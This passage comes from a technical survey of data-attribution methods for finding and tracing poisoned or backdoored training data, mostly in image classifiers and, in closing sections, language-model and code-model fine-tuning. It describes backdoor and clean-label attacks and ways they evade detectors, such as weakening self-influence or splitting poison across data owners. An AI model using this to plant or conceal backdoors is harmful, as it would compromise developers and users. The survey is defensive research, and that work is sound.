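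Checking the results is even harder. The Bergson test needed 400 retrained models to measure the LDS on one small dataset, while Souly and colleagues trained 72 models for their entire study of pretraining poison. Jiao and colleagues consider retraining tests infeasible for larger language models, and the LoRIF team leaves validation at pretraining scale to future work. Developers can now search pretraining data for influential documents, but they have little evidence on whether removing those documents and pretraining again would change the model as predicted.

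## Searching for poison before any failure is known

An attribution score needs a target, and a defender who hasn't seen the model fail has to choose one. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on small pictures of clothing and calculated exactly how one more training step on each example would change the classifier's output for a given picture. The examples ranked in a very different order when the target was the loss than when it was the raw score of a class. More accurate estimates of influence therefore can't help a defender who has chosen a target that the poison doesn't affect.

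### Ranking by self-influence

The simplest choice is self-influence, which uses each training example as its own target. According to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), self-influence is often high for outliers as well as mislabelled examples, so a defender may also flag correct but unusual examples.

Garima and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by changing 10% of the labels. To imitate realistic mistakes, they replaced each one with the wrong label to which a classifier trained on the correct data gave the highest probability. They then ranked all 50,000 pictures by self-influence. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled pictures, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and representer points. A person checking those 10,000 pictures would find about 4,000 wrong labels, four times as many as in a random sample of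 the same size.

The ranking also depended on when the team saved the model. An early checkpoint revealed more mislabelled deer and frogs, while a later one revealed more mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. In a comparison on handwritten digits with 20% random label errors, *f-INE* (2025) found that its own method and TracIn performed almost equally well. Its method did 3.8% better than influence functions and 13.9% better than TRAK.

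But these tests used isolated errors, and examples that support each other have lower self-influence, as the example with several 10s showed. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) calls a related weakness of gradient-based scores the "low-loss penalty". These scores overlook examples that the network already fits well. The problem is worse for self-influence than for other scores because its formula contains the example's gradient twice, so if the gradient shrinks to a tenth of its size, the score shrinks to a hundredth.

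Just, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *LAVA*, compared several scores on a backdoor in CIFAR-10. They added a small square to 2,500 pictures and relabelled them "airplane". TracIn found far fewer of these pictures using self-influence than using the loss on trusted pictures.

### Measuring the effect on trusted data

A defender with a trusted validation set can attribute the model's performance on that set to individual training examples. Influence functions and TracIn score each example by its effect on the validation loss, while Data Shapley scores it by its effect on accuracy or another measure of performance.

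Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, checked training examples from the lowest Shapley value to the highest. On three datasets, this found mislabelled examples early. Leave-one-out scores worked reasonably well for a logistic regression but did about as well as random checking for the other two models.

A low value doesn't necessarily mean anything is wrong with the data. Ghorbani and Zou also valued medical records from 22 British health centres by how much the records helped predict colon cancer. The records from Nottingham had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor in the whole dataset, but in Nottingham the patients with and without a diagnosis had similar ages. A developer who treated low value as evidence of tampering would have wrongly suspected records that only reflected a different group of patients.

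Unusual data also makes influence functions less reliable. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) looked for the ten training examples that contributed most to a model misclassifying a particular test image. All ten had wrong labels when the image was a handwritten digit, but only three did when it was a medical scan from the CheXpert dataset. The other seven included correctly labelled scans with odd patterns or artefacts.

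Backdoors are a more basic problem. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), poisoning 1% of the training pictures produced a backdoor that worked almost every time without changing accuracy on clean pictures. Removing all of that poison would not raise validation accuracy, so a defender using a score based on accuracy would have little reason to suspect it. A stronger trigger doesn't necessarily make the poison easier to find this way. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) proves for a class of simple classifiers that accuracy on clean data rises as the trigger in the training data gets stronger, and reports the same pattern in a neural network.

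Even so, TracIn with trusted pictures was one of the two best methods on Just and colleagues' backdoor, probably because the attacker had changed the labels. Until the network learns to rely on the square, a picture of a truck relabelled as an airplane teaches it that trucks are airplanes, which raises the loss on clean pictures of trucks. TracIn adds up effects over all of training, so it can detect this temporary harm even if the finished model classifies trucks correctly.

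This advantage disappears when the labels are correct. In another test, Just and colleagues blended a picture of a cat into 50 pictures of frogs so that the model would call that cat a frog. The best existing method had to discard roughly 27,000 of the 50,000 training pictures to remove 80% of the poison.

Their own method, LAVA, needed to discard 11,000. It calculates how far the whole training set is from the trusted set, in both features and labels, and ranks each example by how much it adds to that distance, without measuring the effect on a trained classifier. On the backdoor with the square, the first 10,000 pictures it removed included at least 2,000 of the 2,500 poisoned ones. The main tests used 10,000 trusted pictures, but LAVA still did better than the other methods with 500. Just and colleagues warn that poison designed to resemble clean data could evade it.

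Hammoudeh and Lowd's method, FIT, first searches for the test inputs that an attack targets. It takes the inputs that a defender is most worried about and marks those whose predictions depend on an unusually large number of highly influential training examples. The defender doesn't need to know that any of these predictions is wrong. However, FIT can find a backdoor this way only if at least one of the inputs contains the trigger.

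### Randomised experiments

Lin and colleagues measure influence by training many models on random subsets of the data. Their poison tests start from a misclassified input, so they require a known failure. But the defender can train all the models in advance and reuse them for any output that later looks suspicious. The defender can also measure influence on test-set accuracy, though a backdoor may not affect it.

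The probability p of including an example varies between subsets, so the regression that estimates the contributions has to adjust for it. An example counts as 1/p if it is in the subset and −1/(1 − p) if it isn't, apart from a constant scaling factor. With p = 0.2, these values are 5 and −1.25, and their average is

0.2 · 5 − 0.8 · 1.25 = 0

The average is zero for every p. Without this adjustment, an example could get credit just for being in a large subset, where the attack is more likely to work anyway.

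The method also limits false alarms. Each example gets a "knockoff", an imaginary counterpart that the method randomly marks as present or absent but never uses in training. Any contribution that the regression assigns to a knockoff must be noise. The method compares each example with its knockoff and raises the threshold until the estimated share of false alarms is acceptably low.

The table shows results from six tests. In some, the team scored whole sources, such as all of one user's reviews. A warm start means fine-tuning the original model on each subset instead of training a new one. The numbers of models come from the paper's formula.

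| Attack | Examples or sources | Poisoned | Models | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label poison, CIFAR-10 | 4,960 images | 10 | 980 | 96% | 100% |
| Trigger, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 images | 50 | 12,500 | 97% | 54% |
| Trigger, CIFAR-10, warm start | 50,000 images | 50 | 18,700 | 98% | 87% |
| Flipped labels, handwriting | 3,578 users | 10 | 1,900 | 100% | 79% |
| Trigger, ImageNet, warm start | 5,025 web sources | 5 | 740 | 100% | 78% |
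| Trigger, Amazon reviews, warm start | 1,000 users | 11 | 2,600 | 99% | 97% |

The method is much more precise than most outlier tests, partly because it is given a specific output to explain. It also separated different attacks. When Lin and colleagues put three backdoors with different triggers into one dataset, an existing outlier detector grouped nearly all the poisoned images together, along with many clean ones. Their method identified the poisoned images behind each mistake with at least 96% precision and between 66% and 90% recall.

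Grouping the data reduces the number of models needed. The team divided 300,000 reviewers into 300 groups by time and poisoned 15 reviewers in two of the groups. The method first looked for suspicious groups and then searched inside them. With about 1,500 models, it found 60% of the poisoned reviewers and raised almost no false alarms. Without the groups, it found none with the same number of models.

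The number of models in these tests depended on the number of poisoned sources, which a real defender wouldn't know. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) criticises the method for requiring such knowledge and proposes a search that needs neither a known failure nor trusted data.

### Why a backdoor can look like a natural feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no method can detect backdoors in general. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Classifiers trained on these pictures tended to answer "cat" when shown a picture from another class with a hat added. The hats worked as a trigger, but each altered training picture was still a plausible picture of a cat.

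The same dataset could have come from photographers who like putting hats on their cats. The files, the labels and the trained model would be identical, so a detector given only these must return the same result in both cases. It will therefore either raise a false alarm about the photographers or miss the attacker.

Even when nobody has tampered with its training data, an ImageNet classifier will often label a picture of something else "tennis ball" if someone adds a small tennis ball to it. Earlier work found that antlers similarly tend to make CIFAR-10 classifiers predict "deer".

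In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion by proving that a detector which assumes nothing about the attacker can't work universally, except when there are very few possible inputs. The proof doesn't rule out detectors for particular kinds of attack.

An attacker can try to evade a detector by violating any of its assumptions. Outlier tests, for example, rely on a difference in activations between poisoned and clean examples, which an attacker can try to remove. Other methods assume that the trigger is small, but it can be a large object such as a hat. Inverse self-paced learning (ISPL) assumes that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones, but correctly labelled poisoned examples might.

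### Looking for examples that support one another

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. A feature, in their definition, is anything that is either present or absent in an input, such as cat ears, grass or a red square. To measure its strength, they train models on random subsets of the data and look at the training examples that have the feature. Let g(k) be the average margin (the classifier output that datamodels predict) on such an example when it isn't in the subset but k others with the same feature are. Then

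strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Adding one picture of a rare dog breed helps the model recognise other dogs of that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. One more picture with grass in it makes little difference. The formal assumption is that, when a fixed share of the poisoned examples is in the subset, adding one more poisoned example has a larger effect than adding one more example of any other feature that appears in equally many examples.

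This assumption rests on what a backdoor has to do. The model should not give the attacker's answer without poison but should give it with all the poison, so g starts low at g(0), ends high, and must rise steeply somewhere in between. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if another feature is stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defence has no reason to prefer finding the weaker one.

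Nobody knows the feature in advance, so the method searches for the group of examples that has it. Khaddaj and colleagues first calculate datamodels with every training example as a target. This gives a table W with one row and one column per example, where W(z, i) is the weight of example i in predicting the output on example z. They prove that the strength of a feature shared by a group V is approximately

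(average of W(z, i) for z and i in V) − (average of W(z, i) for z in V and i outside V)

For example, suppose a dataset has two poisoned examples, A and B, and three clean ones, C, D and E. The weights are 0.4 among the poisoned examples, 0.1 among the clean ones, and 0.05 between a poisoned and a clean one, including each example's weight on itself. The group {A, B} scores 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35. The clean pair {C, D} scores 0.03, and the mixed pair {A, C} scores 0.025 because B, which supports A, is outside the group. Poisoned examples support each other, which lowers their self-influence but makes them easier to find with this score.

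If the assumption holds by a wide enough margin and the datamodels are accurate enough, the group with the highest score is exactly the poisoned set. However, finding that group is computationally very hard, and commercial software took days on an approximate version of the problem. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore use a shortcut that the proof doesn't cover. They start from a random group and keep swapping its members for examples outside it as long as this raises the group's score. They repeat this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120. Examples that often end up in the final groups get high scores, with smaller groups counting for more.

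The experiments used CIFAR-10 and 100,000 small networks per attack, which took about a day on 16 graphics cards. The team then removed the highest-scoring 10% of the images, or 20% in experiment 2, and retrained. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Experiment | Labels | Poisoned share | No defence | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Khaddaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False | 1.5% | 88% | 74% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
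| 2 | False | 5% | 96% | 95% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 | False | 1.5% | 50% | 10% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 4 | False | 5% | 99% | 96% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| 5 | Correct | 1.5% | 16% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 6 | Correct | 5% | 59% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 7 | Correct | 5% | 26% | 9% | 10% | 4% |
| 8 | Correct | 10% | 51% | 25% | 26% | 3% |

In experiments 5 and 6, the attacker also distorted the pictures to make the network rely on the trigger. The new method stopped all eight attacks almost completely, but ISPL did slightly better in the first six. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points with the new method and by less than one point with ISPL. The new method was clearly better in experiments 7 and 8, where the labels were correct and the pictures were undistorted apart from the trigger.

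Removing so much data limited its precision. With 1.5% of the images poisoned, at most 15% of the removed images could be poison.

### Testing the strongest-feature assumption

To check their assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues put the true poisoned set into the strength formula and tested whether the poisoned images stood out. The images stood out in seven experiments, with AUCs of at least 0.97. The practical search, which has no access to that set, had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.96, so the search itself caused much of the error.

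The assumption failed in experiment 2, where the AUC was only 0.61. As in Lin and colleagues' experiment, a random half of the data contained enough poison for the full attack, so the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. When the team trained on 30% of the data instead, the AUC rose to 0.99. But they diagnosed the problem by looking at the poisoned images, which a real defender can't do. A defender would have to train more models to try several subset sizes, as Lin and colleagues do.

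A backdoor can thus be too effective for this method to detect. The method did detect the attack in experiment 5, which worked on only 16% of triggered images, because a poisoned image can raise the score of the attacker's class without changing the network's final answer. Poison aimed at a single picture may be harder to detect. The network would still recognise correctly labelled frogs with a little cat blended in as frogs, and it might do so without training on the other poisoned frogs.

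The strongest feature is also not necessarily the most visible one. In the theory behind *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, attack success peaks at a certain trigger strength and then declines. *BAN* (2024), which introduces a method for detecting backdoored networks, found that the features of the simple BadNets attack were less prominent inside the network than those of more advanced attacks, even though BadNets worked 99.7% of the time. Prominence here differs from strength as Khaddaj and colleagues define it, but the result shows that a backdoor can succeed without dominating a network's internal features.

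The search can also select natural features. Pictures of a rare dog breed strongly support each other, as do near-identical photographs and pictures of horses with the same photographer's logo. All eight experiments used poisoned data, but a clean dataset also has a strongest feature, and the method would remove the examples that contain it. Removing the horses with the logo might improve the classifier, but removing the only pictures of a rare breed would make it worse, and the score does not distinguish the two cases.

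Defences in other settings have also successfully used the idea that poisoned examples depend on each other. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) examined models that guess the labels of unlabelled examples and then learn from those guesses. Poisoned examples depended mainly on a few other poisons, while clean examples were influenced by many others. The defence recorded how predictions changed during training and separated poisoned from clean examples perfectly in every task tested. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for models that combine several kinds of data, also identifies poisoned examples by their effect as a group. Removing the examples it selected weakened three attacks almost as much as removing all the poison, although the effect on normal performance varied between tasks.

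Khaddaj and colleagues' search would be hard to apply to a language model, even if it didn't require training 100,000 of them. Its table has 2.5 billion entries for CIFAR-10 and would have 10 quadrillion for 100 million documents. Influence functions or TRAK could fill in a smaller table with less retraining, but the low-loss penalty affects both, so they could miss the poison.

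## Tracing a known failure back to the examples that caused it

Suppose a classifier has labelled a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign. The standard scores for how much each training example influenced this answer often rank the poisoned examples low, so removing the highest-scoring examples can miss them.

Standard attribution methods can miss the examples that caused a failure, as Hammoudeh and Lowd showed in a test they made unrealistically easy. They trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes using 10,000 photographs, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros classified a new zero as an airplane about half the time, while those trained with them always did, so the 150 zeros had clearly caused that answer. Yet none of the four standard methods they tried, including influence functions and TracIn, consistently ranked zeros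 among the five most influential examples, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

### Ignoring the size of the gradient

The zeros are easy to learn, so the network's loss on them soon fell far below its loss on most photographs. Their gradients shrank too, and the low-loss penalty lowered their ranking.

TracIn multiplies the lengths of two gradients by the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the target's gradient has a length of 1. A poisoned example with a gradient length of 0.1 and a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09. A clean example that is hard to learn might have a gradient length of 10 and a cosine of only 0.05, and so score 0.5. The clean example ranks higher even though its gradient is nearly perpendicular to the target's. Ranking by cosine alone would put the poisoned example first.

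Renormalised influence divides each gradient by its length. Hammoudeh and Lowd's main version, gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), does this to TracIn:

GAS(z, t) = η₁ · cos₁(z, t) + … + ηₖ · cosₖ(z, t)

Here cosᵢ is the cosine between the gradients of training example z and target t at checkpoint i, and ηᵢ is the step size. The cosine also divides by the length of the target's gradient, which can keep a few checkpoints from dominating the sum. That gradient is largest early in training and whenever the network still predicts a different answer. With GAS, the five highest-ranked examples in the frog and airplane test were consistently zeros.

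Renormalising discards some real information, because an example with a large gradient does move the model further. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested it on ordinary data, by removing the examples that each method ranked highest and retraining. The renormalised scores still did at least as well as the originals at finding examples that a prediction depended on.

A few layers can still dominate a gradient after this correction. In one network, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half the length of the target's gradient. A variant called GAS-L therefore normalises each layer separately.

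*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* gives more recent evidence that standard scores can fail on a simple backdoor. The test used ten triggers in CIFAR-10, each with 50 poisoned images. Given one triggered test image, EK-FAC ranked only 6% of the responsible images in its top 50. TRAK and plain gradient products found 1%, no better than guessing. Cosine similarity between activations found 98.5%. The paper's own method, which measures how much less certain the model would be about the target without a group of examples, found all of them. For a single example, the calculation resembles influence divided by self-influence, which also prevents large gradients from dominating. The comparison did not include GAS, and activation similarity may do worse when the trigger barely changes the activations.

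### Finding the input that was attacked

Hammoudeh and Lowd's FIT uses GAS scores to find which input an attacker targeted. For an ordinary input, the training examples' scores roughly follow a bell curve. For an attacked input, the poisoned examples form a separate bump at the upper end.

To detect the bump, FIT subtracts the median from every score and divides the result by a measure of spread that outliers hardly affect. It then takes the κth largest value, where κ is a small number that the defender chooses. With κ = 10 and 25,000 training examples, this value will be about 3.4 if the scores follow a normal distribution, but at least 8 if 50 poisoned examples each score 8. FIT uses this value to rank each input among those with the same predicted label.

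The ranking was nearly perfect for a speech backdoor, an image backdoor, and a poisoning attack on a text classifier. For a clean-label attack on a single image, the true target ranked first about three times out of four.

FIT then removes all training examples that score above a cutoff and retrains the model. If the model still gives the wrong answer, FIT recalculates the scores and removes more examples. The attack always stops working on that input, because FIT repeats these steps until the error is gone. The more informative results are how much clean data FIT removes and whether the backdoor still works on other inputs. The table shows the results with GAS.

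| Attack | Poisoned examples | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 30 for each of 10 digits | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 |
| Image backdoor | 150 | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 |
| Text poison | 50 | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 |
| Clean-label image poison | 50 | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 |

By these figures, roughly 70% to 95% of the removed examples were poisoned, a far higher share than with most outlier tests. Removing the examples traced from one failing input also nearly disabled the backdoors on other inputs. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 4.7% for speech and from 90.5% to 11.9% for images.

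Hammoudeh and Lowd expect the method to struggle if there are fewer poisoned examples than κ, or if poison makes up so much of the data (10%, for example) that it no longer stands out. An attacker could also try to make each poisoned example look less influential. When Hammoudeh and Lowd optimised the clean-label attack to do this, the area under the precision-recall curve fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

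### Clearing the innocent examples

Instead of scoring examples one by one, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, repeatedly rule out groups that had nothing to do with the failure. Their method works as follows:

1. Calculate a last-layer gradient for each training example, but replace its label with an answer that gives every class the same probability. This gradient indicates how the model would change if it forgot the example.
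2. Split the examples into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. For each cluster, fine-tune the model to give the know-nothing answer on its members while keeping its answers on all other examples. This is a fast approximation of unlearning the cluster.
4. Check the loss on the failing input, paired with the wrong answer. If the loss hasn't risen, the cluster is innocent and can be set aside.
5. Split the remaining examples again, and stop when there is no innocent cluster left to remove.

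In a BadNets test on CIFAR-10, the model's average loss on the wrong answer was 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91%. The loss fell to 0.02 after the model unlearned a clean cluster of training images, but rose to 6.91, a probability of 0.1%, after it unlearned a poisoned cluster. This difference is easy to detect, even though removing any single poisoned image would have had almost no effect.

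Shan and colleagues tested their method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 failures for each. Its precision was at least 98.4% and its recall at least 96.8%. On one graphics card, tracing a failure took 11 minutes for BadNets on CIFAR-10 and about three and a half hours for a dataset of 2.6 million faces. Influence functions had precision and recall below 69% in the BadNets test on CIFAR-10, and had not finished after 15 days on ImageNet. Spectral signatures did well on digital triggers, but their precision was 43% when the trigger was a pair of real eyeglasses and 2% for a backdoor in a malware detector.

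The poisoned images that the method missed were mostly harmless. With the eyeglasses, removing the missed images before training lowered the attack's success rate by only 0.08 percentage points, compared with 1.02 points for removing the same number of randomly chosen poisoned images.

The same test can help tell poison from an ordinary mistake. If unlearning either half of the data changes the wrong answer, Shan and colleagues treat the failure as unrelated to poisoning. This gave no false alarms on 100 ordinary mistakes for each dataset, or on errors caused by altering only the test input. However, an attacker might design a failure that would be traced to an innocent data supplier. Shan and colleagues want reliable records of where the data came from, and a human to confirm the result before anyone is blamed.

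The method's weak point is its clustering, which can split the poison between two clusters. If each contains enough poison to sustain the attack, the model will keep making the mistake after unlearning either one, and neither will be identified as the cause. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *UTrace* for training data from several owners. Even ideal unlearning of one owner's data can fail if just two owners hold copies of the same poison. They also found that an attacker can exploit the difference between real unlearning and the approximation in Poison Forensics.

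Rose and colleagues' own method again uses gradient similarity, and scores each owner by the most relevant examples in that owner's data. Suppose 50 of an owner's 10,000 examples are poisoned and score 0.9, while the rest score about zero. The average over all 10,000 is 0.0045, but the average over the top 50 is 0.9. They report that this method worked against ten attacks on images, text and malware detection, including attacks spread over several owners.

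### Comparing the failure with a second input

Common classes also make tracing harder. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, found that Poison Forensics and GAS both performed worse when the training data was unbalanced. A participant who contributes many genuine pictures of speed limit signs can also have a large influence on the answer "speed limit", because those pictures make the network more likely to give it.

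The solution is to calculate a second score for the same answer paired with an unrelated input, which can be random noise. Participants with many genuine speed limit signs have high scores for both inputs. An attacker's score is high for the failing picture but low for the unrelated input, because the poisoned examples teach the model to answer "speed limit" mainly when the sticker is present.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Influence*, apply a similar idea to individual training examples. They compare the failing input with altered copies of itself, which requires only one failure and no knowledge of the attack. The method, Δ-Influence, has five steps:

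1. Pair the failing picture with the model's wrong answer and use EK-FAC to calculate the influence of every training example.
2. Make several altered copies of the picture. Each copy gets a random label and one standard change, such as a blur, a rotation or different colours.
3. Calculate the influence of every training example on each copy, and subtract its original influence.
4. Flag a training example if its influence drops by more than a threshold on almost all the copies. Allowing one exception usually works best.
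5. Remove the flagged examples and retrain, or use a faster unlearning algorithm.

A poisoned example links this trigger to this wrong answer, so changing both should sharply reduce its influence. A clean example may score high for unrelated reasons, so its influence should rise on some altered copies and fall on others.

For example, suppose a poisoned image and a clean image both have an influence of 9 on the original failure. On five altered copies, the poisoned image scores between −1 and 2, so its influence drops by at least 7 each time. The clean image scores 2, 11, 8, 1 and 10, so its influence drops by more than 5 on only two copies. With a threshold of 5 and one exception allowed, Δ-Influence flags the poisoned image and keeps the clean one.

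### How well Δ-Influence worked

Li and colleagues tested the method with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They used three attacks:

- BadNets adds a small patch to pictures and changes their labels.
- The frequency attack spreads a faint pattern over the whole picture, designed to be hard to see and hard to detect by frequency analysis, and also changes the labels.
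- Witches' Brew makes tiny changes to correctly labelled pictures so that their gradients push the network towards the wrong answer on one particular target.

The team poisoned 500 images in CIFAR-10 and 125 in CIFAR-100, except in the BadNets attack on CIFAR-100, where they poisoned 350. A defence counted as successful if retraining brought the attack success rate below 5%. Δ-Influence succeeded in all six settings, and the next best methods, EK-FAC and activation clustering, succeeded in three. The table gives each method's precision, then its recall.

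| Setting | Δ-Influence | EK-FAC | TRAK | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Frequency detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency | 13.3% / 100% | 2.9% / 100% | 1.4% / 71% | 2.2% / 99% | 1.3% / 88% | 0.4% / 3% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 3.3% / 19% | 0.8% / 17% | 1.0% / 50% | 2.1% / 93% | 1.4% / 97% | 10.2% / 94% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 17.6% / 99% | 2.8% / 67% | 1.9% / 94% | 2.2% / 95% | 3.6% / 88% | 8.0% / 72% |
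| CIFAR-100, frequency | 2.9% / 100% | 0.9% / 97% | 0.5% / 97% | 0.6% / 100% | 0.5% / 78% | 0.1% / 2% |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 2.1% / 62% | 0.4% / 47% | 0.2% / 48% | 0.3% / 55% | 0.3% / 35% | 1.8% / 78% |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 37.3% / 97% | 3.2% / 70% | 1.4% / 100% | 1.6% / 96% | 1.3% / 83% | 5.3% / 86% |

Δ-Influence had the highest precision in five of the six settings, but its precision was still low. In the frequency attack on CIFAR-10 it was 13.3%, so removing the 500 poisoned images would mean discarding about 3,800 images in total. EK-FAC would discard about 17,200, more than a third of the dataset. Most of the other methods were little better than picking images at random, which would have a precision of 1% on CIFAR-10.

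Using many altered copies of each image would eliminate most false alarms if the drops were independent. Suppose a clean image has a 30% chance of a large drop on each of eight copies, and the method flags images with at least seven large drops. With independent drops, it would flag only 0.13% of the clean images, or about 64 of the 49,500 in CIFAR-10. In the frequency attack, it flagged about 3,300. The drops are probably far from independent, since all the copies come from one picture and usually have a label other than the attacker's.

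Li and colleagues also tested the two kinds of change separately. In the CIFAR-10 frequency attack, changing only the label still found every poisoned image, but precision fell to 6.3%, so it would discard about 7,900 images. Changing only the picture raised precision to 28.9% but found just 26% of the poison, too little to stop this attack, which still works unless nearly all of its poison is removed. In two of the three CIFAR-100 settings, however, changing only the picture gave lower precision than changing only the label. Changing both gave the highest precision in every setting except the CIFAR-10 frequency attack.

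The threshold is harder to choose in practice than in these experiments. The team tuned all the detectors on a small validation set to balance detection against false alarms. This tuning requires knowing which images are poisoned. They report that a threshold of zero is generally a good starting point. An investigator could also follow FIT and start with a strict threshold, retrain, and loosen it only if the failure persists.

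### Why removing a fifth of the poison was enough

In the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 97 of the 500 poisoned images (19.4%). Its AUC was 0.38, worse than guessing, because most poisoned images ranked below the typical clean one. Still, retraining without the images it flagged reduced the attack success rate to 0%.

When Li and colleagues then removed the other 80.6% of the poisoned images and kept the 97, the attack still worked every time. The result was the same on CIFAR-100, where removing the 62.4% of the poisoned images that the method had found stopped the attack, while removing the remaining 37.6% had no effect. Li and colleagues conclude that only a few of the images in a Witches' Brew attack make it work, and that Δ-Influence finds those images. This agrees with the eyeglasses test and with Yang and colleagues' finding that many poisoned images have little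 effect.

The comparison wasn't entirely fair, however, because the flagged set had a precision of 3.3% and so also contained about 2,800 clean images, while the other set contained only poison. Some of those clean images may also have supported the wrong answer, for example because they resembled the target and had the attacker's label. Removing only the 97 poisoned images would have shown whether the clean ones contributed. The results are also averages over only three random seeds, and each attack has a single target, so 0% and 100% may represent very few trials.

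Even with this uncertainty, the experiment shows that recall can be a poor guide to whether a defence will work. The false alarms did modest harm here, with test accuracy at 91.0% after removing the flagged images and 92.2% after removing only the other poisoned ones.

### Choosing where to start

Using a known poisoned training image as the attribution target, instead of the failing input, is unreliable. When Δ-Influence started from a known poisoned image in the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, it found only 8.4% of the poison, and the attack still worked every time. On CIFAR-100, the same approach found 84% of the poison and stopped the attack.

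This is likely because the model's prediction on a clean-label poisoned image doesn't depend much on the other poisoned images. If the image shows a dog and its label is "dog", thousands of ordinary dog pictures already support that prediction. The poisoned images together change the prediction on the target, which looks different and which the attacker hasn't altered. With BadNets or the frequency attack, a poisoned training image has the same trigger and false label as the failure, so Li and colleagues say tracing can also start from that image. But an investigator usually doesn't know which kind of attack it was.

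Additional failing inputs help when the attack has a trigger. Li and colleagues tested this on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, by keeping only training images that stood out for several failing inputs. The table shows precision.

| Attack and method | 1 failing input | 5 failing inputs | 10 failing inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, Δ-Influence | 49.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| BadNets, EK-FAC | 22.1% | 34.2% | 48.9% |
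| Frequency, Δ-Influence | 25.8% | 27.5% | 28.7% |
| Frequency, EK-FAC | 10.5% | 21.8% | 24.2% |

Both methods ended both attacks even with one failing input, so extra inputs mainly reduced how much clean data was removed. For BadNets, accuracy after EK-FAC rose from 68.7% with one input to 77.8% with ten. Δ-Influence reached 79.7% with one and gained almost nothing from more. EK-FAC with ten failures can come close to Δ-Influence with one if it flags only the images that stood out for several inputs. Without that filter, EK-FAC's precision with ten failures was only 26.6% for BadNets and 12.9% for the frequency attack. Using several inputs doesn't help against Witches' Brew, where there is only one failing input to find.

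For a language model, the investigator also has to decide which part of a bad response to trace. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues tried to trace responses containing an answer and an explanation back to backdoored training examples. Comparing gradients of the loss on the whole response gave an AUC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Using the margin of the answer alone raised the AUC to 0.73. The explanation apparently obscured the part that the backdoor had changed, since tracing the explanation alone also did worse than guessing.

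Tracing can also work on generated text when the target is well chosen. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) introduces CodeTracer, which starts from a malicious code completion and looks for the fine-tuning examples that caused it. It missed less than 3% of the backdoored examples, and in one test it wrongly flagged only 40 of 80,000 clean ones. Removing the flagged examples lowered the attack success rate to 3% or less in every case.

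## Finding planted examples in language-model fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data for a language model usually has no class labels that a detector could use to group examples. Each example pairs an instruction with an answer that can run to hundreds of words. Two good answers to the same instruction may look quite different, and a poisoned answer may differ from a clean one in only a few words.

GradSentry and GraCeFul work without labels, but GradSentry's tests all used the same conspicuous malicious link. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined a less obvious attack, in which contributors plant examples that make the finished model leak a company's proprietary data. The study tested three anomaly detectors for text and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most configurations found no poisoned examples, because they were ordinary, relevant instructions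 and answers with no harmful content.

### Common words hide the poison

Attribution should do better because it estimates how training on an example changes the model. But the gradient of a text combines the gradients of all its tokens, most of which are harmless.

For example, suppose every answer has 50 tokens, every token's gradient has the same length, and the gradients of different tokens are perpendicular. If a bad answer shares only one token with the poisoned example that caused it, the cosine similarity of their gradients is 1/50, or 0.02. A clean example that shares ten common tokens with the bad answer has a similarity of 0.2, so it ranks above the poisoned example.

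*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (ICML 2026) tries to remove this noise. An earlier 2025 version measured how useful individual words were for finding unsafe examples in the fine-tuning data of Llama-3-8B. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.27 when the attribution target was the gradient of "commit", 0.18 for "poison", 0.07 for "the" and 0.04 for "and".

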